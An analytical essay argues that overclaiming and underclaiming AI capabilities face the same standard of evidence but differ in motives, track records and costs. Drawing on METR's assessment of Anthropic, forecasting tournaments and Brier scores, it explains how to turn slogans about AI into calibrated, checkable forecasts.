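The claims that AI has solved mathematics and that language models can't do original mathematics are both wrong. People who call these errors symmetric may mean that the same standard of evidence applies to both, that both sides have equal motives to get things wrong, that both have been wrong equally often, or that both errors do equal harm. Only the first is true without qualification.

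### The same standard

Overclaiming and underclaiming both misstate the same evidence. If a measurement shows that AI completes 40% of some kind of task, it refutes both "AI does nearly all of them" and "AI does hardly any." So if someone objects to the other side's evidence, the same objection has to count against their own.

In 2026, a critic of AI hype examined claims about Anthropic's Claude Mythos. One was that it could turn flaws in Firefox into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for an earlier model. The critic pointed out that Anthropic had tested it on an imitation of Firefox that lacked some important defenses, and that nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate fell to 4.4%. The critic then cited an "independent" analysis in which much smaller models had found many of the flaws whose discovery had made Mythos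 famous.

A reader replied that the critic was stricter with one side than the other. The company behind the analysis wasn't independent, because its business depends on the best models mattering less than the software around them. It had shown the small models flaws it had already selected instead of making them search, and it didn't report how often they raised false alarms. The reader was asking the critic's own questions about who ran a test, what the model had to do and what the headline left out. Both sets of objections are good, and they are compatible.

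Applying one standard to both sides doesn't mean the truth lies halfway between them. If one person says that AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and another denies it, the first is right.

### What a motive shows

AI companies gain from overclaiming because impressive models attract customers and investors. Critics can gain from underclaiming because skeptical columns find an audience. Professionals may also underclaim out of pride in skills that took them 20 years to learn, and it is a relief to hear that a frightening technology doesn't work. The incentive to overclaim is much larger, since nobody earns billions of dollars by underclaiming.

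A motive to make a claim lowers the weight of testimony because it makes people more likely to make the claim even if it is false. Suppose you give even odds that a new model can do some task. A disinterested tester would report success 90% of the time if the model can do it and 5% of the time if it can't. The likelihood ratio is 18, so the report raises your probability from 50% to about 95%. The company selling the model would also report success 90% of the time if the model can do the task, but 45% of the time if it can't. The likelihood ratio for its report is only 2, which raises your probability to about 67%.

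If you think a company has a 50% chance of having succeeded, and it would report success whatever happened, its announcement should leave your estimate at 50%. A seller's motive can therefore make a claim of success worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim evidence of failure. People who answer an announcement with "they would say that" have a reason to ignore it, but they need other evidence to show that it is false.

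Motives matter much less when outsiders can check the result. Anthropic had a lot to gain from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but this did not affect the proof checkers. Statements against the speaker's interest, such as Cherny's admission that Claude still makes mistakes on huge programs, also deserve extra weight.

### Is denial a form of grief?

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who began working with neural networks in 1989, attributes skepticism about AI to fear. In late 2025 he wrote in VentureBeat that the public had fallen into "a collective state of AI denial". He argued that denial is the first stage of grief, and that people are grieving because humans may soon lose their "cognitive supremacy".

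If fear were the main explanation, we would expect the most frightened people to be the most dismissive. But many people who expect a catastrophe rate AI's abilities very highly, including Rosenberg, who has warned about superintelligence for well over a decade. He could answer that they have got past the first stage, but then his theory fits frightened people whether or not they doubt AI, and it is hard to see what would count against it.

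He offers no evidence about what skeptics feel. He cites a McKinsey report that 20% of organizations derive tangible value from generative AI and a Deloitte survey in which 85% had increased their AI investment in 2025. Those figures measure adoption and spending, and a skeptic could also cite them to show how far the value trails the investment.

Some people probably doubt AI because it scares them. That would explain their doubt without showing that it is mistaken. Enthusiasm could equally come from a hope of getting rich or never having to work again, and that would not refute any benchmark result.

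Richard Stevens, a lawyer and author, objects to the label "denialist" in *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, a Mind Matters reply to another version of Rosenberg's essay. He argues that calling people denialists lets you declare victory without answering them. He also distinguishes denialism, the rejection of established facts despite overwhelming proof, from denial, an ordinary reaction to bad news. He thinks Rosenberg shifts from one to the other and names no one who holds the views he attacks.

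Stevens works for a center that promotes "human exceptionalism", and Rosenberg runs an AI company, so both have a stake in the matter. But Stevens is right that the VentureBeat essay doesn't name any skeptics, as anyone can check by reading it. Mounk also uses the word "denialists", but he quotes someone his readers can look up.

Stevens accepts that some claims, such as "AI systems never improve", would be denialism. So the word "denialism" is usable if the writer applies it to a specific claim and gives the evidence against that claim. The same goes for "hype", and calling a result hype can also be a way to avoid reading the proof.

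### Insiders know more and have more to sell

People inside AI companies can see models that nobody else can use, and they have the most to gain from praising those models. Taking their word for everything would be a mistake, and so would ignoring them.

Warnings about danger are especially hard to interpret. Some critics regard them as advertising, since a model too dangerous to release must be powerful. The critic of the Mythos claims suggested that Anthropic might be building interest in a model that wasn't ready, ahead of a share sale. The reader replied that companies don't usually advertise by publishing their own mistakes when outsiders would have struggled to find them. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a British MP asks about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. A pause could reflect caution, marketing or an ordinary delay, and outsiders can't tell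 which without knowing what the model does.

METR tried to get around this problem in its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees spent 11 weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

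METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, as Bot Mutiny also reports. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

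The public figures therefore support "faster" much better than "twice as fast". METR also relied on evidence that readers can't see, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes METR's comment that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

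People disagree about how far to rely on METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) concludes flatly that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

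These are good reasons to want other assessors, but METR has criticized Anthropic in public more than once. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was weak evidence. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

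That review concerns a case in which an AI company may have underclaimed. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

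The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out an important doubt. It also shows that a company's motives depend on its audience, since a large number helps sell a product but a number below the threshold is more convenient in a risk report.

In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both this figure and METR's factor of two could be right. Better models come from more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

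Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and computers for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the pace with the same computers takes 3² = 9 times as much labor. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her guess to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. The match with the poll is weak confirmation because it depends on rough assumptions. Also, programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

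Outsiders who relied on released models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Even the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the field closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. An outsider who saw no acceleration was wrong, but may have claimed as much as the public evidence supported. Mowshowitz argues that insiders' statements were evidence too, since they had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. People seem to have discounted those statements too heavily in this case.

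AI companies still largely decide who gets access to their models. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a top British safety institute for testing. On December 3, the UK government said in an answer published by Parliament that Britain's AI Security Institute had a strong relationship with Anthropic and continued to test the most capable models before deployment.

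A committee of British MPs has also asked for METR's full report. Anthropic replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). It broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to hand over the redacted material, while accepting that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026). Confidential access would give a second group of people, with different motives, a chance to check METR's work, though the public still could not.

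### Who has been right so far?

Dated claims are the fairest evidence about each side's judgment, provided one scores them by their own terms.

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and almost all of it within 12. That September, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) estimated in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* that AI was writing about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. As a forecast about the whole industry, Amodei's prediction was wrong. Even Google reported only 75% in April 2026, a month after the longer deadline. A commenter on the article points out that Amodei may have meant Anthropic alone, in which case the forecast could have been right. If AI writes 90% of the world's code in 2027, the industry-wide forecast will still have been wrong, because it was mainly about when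 this would happen.

In January 2026, Amodei forecast that models might do all of software engineering in six to 12 months. On the public evidence the forecast looks likely to fail, but nobody can mark it wrong before January 2027, and even then he could point out that he only said "might". Another Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, said in August 2025 that very powerful AI would be "buildable" by the end of 2026. A company could conceivably become able to build it without outsiders knowing, so public evidence may not settle the claim even after the deadline.

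After the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, skeptics also made claims about the pace of AI progress. Sriram Krishnan, a White House official, said that the idea of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz objects that a forecast about the next few years can't be disproved within a few months, and that GPT-5 was in any case on trend. Others said that progress had stalled, which was badly wrong for programming and mathematics. The longest time horizon has since grown from about two hours to as many as 27. Some of the same people said that AI investment was a bubble, but that is a separate question that better models don't settle.

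One skeptic put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. The same skeptic wrote in 2025 that agents were unlikely to improve rapidly, because developers had no huge collection of examples to train them on. The reason was plausible, but agents did improve rapidly. The period covered by the AGI forecast won't end for years.

A more careful skeptical essay appeared on security expert Bruce Schneier's website in August 2026. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* argued that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It divided AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and said that no AI had yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

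The essay's "nowhere near" was out of date for solving stated problems within two months, when OpenAI released its 372 results, only about a fifth of which were counterexamples. The point about theory has held up better. Nobody has yet identified a new theory in the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, though nobody has understood them well enough to rule one out. The essay also predicted that AI would eventually develop this kind of creativity, and guessed that it would be "sooner rather than later". That forecast was much more accurate than the essay's description of what AI could do at the time.

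Forecasters who try to be neutral also make errors. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure is within her first range and far below her second guess, so she may have overcorrected, though the change of tasks makes this hard to tell.

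This handful of claims can't show which side has the better judgment, because whoever picks the claims can decide the result. Enthusiasts look foolish if the list starts with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists and adds Amodei's first forecast and the false claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but skeptics do if it starts with the August 2025 claims of a stall. Fame also distorts the selection, since people remember what a chief executive predicted but may forget that a columnist called the same technology useless.

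Claims without dates make denial look worse than hype. If AI does something, that refutes anyone who said it never would and confirms anyone who said it someday would. Until then, neither claim can be settled. So while AI is improving, failed denials and successful predictions accumulate even if both sides are equally careless. A fair comparison would choose the people and the period first, and then score every dated claim they made.

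### Old failures and old successes

While models are improving, the old failures that one side cites are also more misleading than the old successes that the other side cites. If a model could write a certain program last year, it can normally still write it, and newer models usually can too. A failure last year is weaker evidence of what the model's successor can do.

Time horizons now double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. Suppose the best model's horizon was two hours a year ago and is 20 hours today. If success rates fall with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did, they are roughly as follows.

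| Length of task | Success rate a year ago | Success rate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 64% | 92% |
| 10 hours | 21% | 64% |
| 100 hours | 4% | 21% |

A person who learned a year ago that AI usually succeeds at one-hour tasks and usually fails at ten-hour tasks is now wrong about the ten-hour tasks. The belief about one-hour tasks is still true, though it understates what AI can do. The belief that AI usually fails at 100-hour tasks is also still true, so old failures mislead most when the task was only somewhat too hard for AI at the time.

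Even careful studies go out of date. If nine months pass between collecting data and publishing them, horizons grow by a factor of about 5.7. People still quote METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down by 19% as if it described today's tools, though METR (2025) itself called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting. In the same progress report, METR described an agent whose code often passed all the tests but "very rarely passed manual review". Models have since improved in both respects, so anyone quoting either result should give its date.

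Old successes can also mislead. A company may withdraw or change a model, and Claude Opus 4.7 did markedly worse than its predecessor on one test of finding information in long texts. A high score may also have been misleading from the start because the answers had leaked.

The argument depends on how fast models are improving at the task. The tenfold figure comes from software tasks with checkable answers. Models seem to be improving more slowly at designing research or judging philosophical arguments, so a year-old failure at those tasks may still be informative. A failure from last week, with a current model and proper tools, counts as much as a success from the same week. Because "the next model will do it" is a forecast, the way to answer an old failure is to run the task again.

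### What each error costs

Even if someone has no idea which side is more often right, one mistake may cost them much more than the other. Suppose a bank has to decide whether criminals can use AI to break into its systems. Let *c*₁ be the cost of acting as if the capability exists when it doesn't, and *c*₂ the cost of failing to act when it does. If *p* is the probability that the capability exists, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*₁ from being wrong, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* *c*₂. Acting is better when

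*p* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If unnecessary precautions would waste $1 million and a break-in would cost the bank $9 million more than being prepared, the bank should prepare when the probability that the capability exists is above 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. At a probability of 20%, the expected cost is $0.8 million if the bank prepares and $1.8 million if it doesn't, so it should prepare even though it thinks the capability probably doesn't exist.

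For other decisions, overestimating AI is the more expensive error. A manager who dismisses a team of programmers because AI can supposedly replace them might lose $9 million if it can't, while keeping the team might waste $1 million if it can. Dismissing the team then makes sense only if the chance that AI can replace it is above 90%. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of each capability should prepare for the break-in and also keep the programmers, and these choices are consistent. So neither hype nor denial is the more expensive error in general.

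METR called it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, and the formula also explains why that matters. Such a threshold is meant to give people time to prepare. If being late does much more harm than being early, they should start preparing before they are sure.

None of this is a reason to adjust one's beliefs. The formula already accounts for the stakes, so anyone who also adjusts the probability for them counts them twice. Suppose the bank's security chief thinks the probability is 5% but calls it 15% because a break-in would be so bad. The bank then acts, at an expected cost of $0.95 million instead of $0.45 million for not acting.

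An inflated estimate also affects decisions it wasn't meant to influence. A campaigner who thinks there is an even chance that AI can do expert programming may say 95% so that banks will take the danger seriously. The manager whose threshold for laying off programmers is 90% hears the same number and lays them off. A skeptic who says 5% to protect the programmers' jobs makes the opposite mistake, because the bank also hears that number and leaves its systems unchanged.

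## What would a calibrated assessment require?

A person is calibrated when their stated confidence matches outcomes, so about 70% of the claims they give a 70% chance turn out true. A campaigner who says 95% when he thinks the chance is 50% is no longer calibrated.

Calibration is different from taking the middle position. Suppose an enthusiast thinks agents complete 90% of some kind of task and a skeptic thinks they complete 10%. Splitting the difference gives 50%, which is wrong by 40 percentage points if either is right.

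In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes making this mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and his forecasts were too low. He could instead have given each trend a probability and said that the result would probably be close to one or the other.

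### Keeping score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

over all of a person's forecasts. The outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total if the claim is true and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it is false.

Imagine an enthusiast who gives every claim about AI 95% and a skeptic who gives every claim 5%.

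| Forecaster | Score if half the claims are true | Score if seven in ten are true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enthusiast (always 95%) | 0.4525 | 0.2725 |
| Skeptic (always 5%) | 0.4525 | 0.6325 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If half the claims are true, both do much worse than someone who always says 50%. If seven in ten are true, the enthusiast does far better than the skeptic, but still slightly worse than the person who always says 50%. The enthusiast beats that person only if more than 72.5% of the claims are true. If three in ten are true, the enthusiast and the skeptic swap the scores they had at seven in ten. The formula is symmetric, so any difference between their scores depends on how many of the claims are true.

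Calibration isn't enough by itself. If half the claims are true, a person who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding which ones to believe. That person's Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecasts, is 0.25. Someone who gives half the claims 90% and the other half 10%, and is calibrated at both levels, gets a better score of 0.09.

### From a slogan to a statement

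Nobody can score "coding is solved" until somebody fills in the blanks. The following steps work for enthusiastic and skeptical claims alike.

1. *Restate the claim so that it can be resolved.* People who disagree about AI should be able to agree on whether the statement came true.
2. *Name the model and the date.*
3. *State in advance what would count against it.* *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the predictions of an essay that expected AGI by 2027, and specifies what evidence would reverse each verdict.
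4. *Look for the rate,* not the best or the worst case.
5. *Check the elicitation before concluding that a model can't do something.* It may have lacked tools, time or a clear prompt.
6. *Ask who verified the result,* and whether they had a reason to want it to be true or false.
7. *Give a probability.* Some forecasters then do a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that they were wrong and work out the likeliest reason.
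8. *Set a date for review.* In August, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, returned to his claim of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He thinks it was probably true at the time, but that the models are now close.

The exact wording of a forecasting question can affect the answer more than the forecaster's view of AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave only 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. A solution counts only when the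 Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes it, and the institute waits at least two years after publication to do so.

The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", although AI settled the prize question about fluids in September 2026. Mayland's forecast of 2% will score 0.0004, which is nearly perfect. Someone who foresaw the proof but forecast 90% without reading the rules would score 0.81.

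*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses stricter wording. The AI must be "operating independently", and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. The Riemann proof may never count, because an expert guided Claude through months of work. Someone who wants to know what AI can do should ask about the proof itself, such as whether it has passed a proof checker, and ask separately how much people helped.

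### Two slogans, restated

Here are two statements for "coding is solved" and two for "AI cannot do original mathematics". The probabilities are judgments, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

| Slogan | Statement that can be resolved | Probability that it is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding is solved | If researchers test Claude Fable 5.2 on a random sample of professional programming requests, weighted by hours, reviewers who don't know who wrote each change will accept its work at least as often as experienced programmers' work, and it will cost less including review. | 15% |
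| Coding is solved | By June 30, 2027, a public model will earn full credit in all five attempts on at least 50 of ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks. | 35% |
| AI cannot do original mathematics | As of December 5, 2026, no AI has proved a research-level theorem without mathematical help from people and without access to an existing proof. | Below 1% |
| AI cannot do original mathematics | At the end of 2027, a panel of five specialists, named in advance, will find no concept introduced by AI that other mathematicians use in their own papers. | 60% |

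The 15% reflects agents' unreliability on hard changes and the small gains in older code. It would be lower if maintainers didn't also reject many human patches. The statement begins with "if" because researchers may never run the study, and a lack of data shouldn't count in either side's favor.

On ExpertCrowd-SWE, no model currently earns full credit in all five attempts on more than 20 tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow almost fourfold by the end of June, which could be enough. But some of the tests may be faulty, as OpenAI found in two older benchmarks.

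First Proof's June round has already refuted the first statement about mathematics, because the systems worked without human help on problems whose proofs nobody had published. A skeptic can reply that their proofs only adapted known techniques, but that is a different claim, closer to the last statement in the table. The last statement is hard to forecast because even a good new concept may take more than a year to spread.

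### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Most published forecasts of AI's test scores have been too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, were at the extreme upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

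A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

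A single surprise doesn't prove poor calibration, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not four times as strong, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

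Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median didn't beat the rule either.

People who follow AI closely did better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

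| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
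| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were close on two of the benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tests may have lowered scores. They badly underestimated revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the gap, because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

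The misses were larger in 2026. Between April 20 and May 11, LEAP asked how long a task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

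AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize stature was about 2054. AI solved one less than two years after the survey. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts, however, were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, described rapid automation of AI research leading to superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised the figure to 75%, which means that a year of predicted progress takes 16 months.

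A central version of their model put the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's November result corresponds to about five hours. Closing that gap would take more than 16 months at the current doubling time. The conversion is rough, and unreleased models may be ahead, but the forecast was a large overestimate.

Todd thinks AI company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they expect in six months takes six to 18 months. This fits one case well. Mayland recalls that in early 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI released its proof about 20 months later.

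People have also overestimated how much AI helps its users. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do molecular biology lab work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 forecasters made before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete all three main tasks without language models and 27% would with them. In the trial, 6.6% succeeded without language models and 5.2% with them, or about five people and four people. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but it is strong evidence against a 27% success rate with language models.

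METR's first trial with programmers had a similar result. Everyone predicted that AI would save time, but it slowed the programmers down. Two trials of older models aren't many, but they suggest that people can underestimate a model's test scores and still overestimate how much it helps users. Superforecasters were the most accurate group in the laboratory study, though they had been the least accurate on benchmarks. They gave low estimates both times, so their accuracy in the laboratory study may be due more to general caution than to a better understanding of AI.

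So far, then, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities, especially in mathematics. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress more than forecasts of fast progress, but not to add a fixed correction to every forecast. Experts who had concluded from past benchmark results that AI always does better than expected would have predicted the laboratory study's results even less accurately.

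### Agreeing on a test beforehand

Pre-registration means writing down a prediction, or a plan for analyzing results, before seeing the data. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how different results would change their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. After the trial, 65 of them answered again. Their median risk estimate for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, which may explain some of the convergence.

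In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. They have to choose a question on which their views imply different results. Suppose the enthusiast gives an outcome a 60% chance and the skeptic gives it 50%. If it occurs, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2 in the enthusiast's favor, and an observer who began with even odds between the two views should move to about 55% for the enthusiast's. If the enthusiast had given it 80% and the skeptic 20%, the ratio would be 4, and the observer should move to 80%.

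Benchmark forecasts often fail this test. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far off, because the benchmarks leave out too much. The 2022 tournament also found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. An enthusiast and a skeptic who both expect high scores would learn more by jointly testing whether agents can maintain a large program for six months.

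Outside evaluators with access to internal data can provide evidence that neither side has. METR's November assessment of Anthropic changed forecasts substantially within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combine METR's factor of 2 with AI's 80% share of it, and conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8). Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI could replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now think AI will probably be able to do this in 2027 unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed.

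Publishing such changes and the reasons for them is good practice. But with METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, AI's contribution ranges from 1.2 to 2.4 by the same calculation.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests ways to depend less on single assessments. Companies would regularly track measures such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. Governments would set up confidential reporting and could publish industry-wide totals, which would reveal less about any one company. Outsiders still couldn't test the strongest models themselves, but they would have a series of figures to compare.

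### What is hard to score

Some claims are hard to score even after careful rewording. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor. This is far more precise than Huang's "AGI has arrived", but a panel vote still decides whether such a system exists. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that one does. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050.

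Questions of this kind can also confuse the people who report the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to correct an early result because of the way one question asked panelists to predict other people's judgments. The blogger titotal, an outside critic, published a full explanation of the error.

A hit rate without probabilities is also hard to interpret. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its 48% rate of full hits would be excellent for predictions made with 50% confidence but poor for those with 90%. Publishing the misses is still much better than what most commentators do.

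### What a reader without expertise can do

Anyone can check whether a claim specifies the model, the date, the number of attempts and who verified the result, though few people can check a proof in number theory or a change to Django. A claim that specifies none of these should hardly change a reader's mind, whichever side it favors.

Readers can also get a reasonable forecast without knowing the field. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that experts are often poor forecasters in their own area, and that combining many people's predictions often beats them. So the median of several independent forecasts is usually a better guide than the most famous person's opinion. AI can help too. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and ordinary chatbots are about six months behind. It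 is less clear how well AI forecasters do on conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect the stock market.

Readers can check a commentator's calibration without technical knowledge. Suppose she makes 20 dated claims about AI and sounds about 95% sure of each. If she is calibrated, about one should prove false. If the claims are independent, the chance that four or more are false is only about 1.6%. Claims about AI are often related, so a reader should allow for a few more misses before concluding that she is overconfident. The same test works for a commentator who is equally sure that AI will fail.
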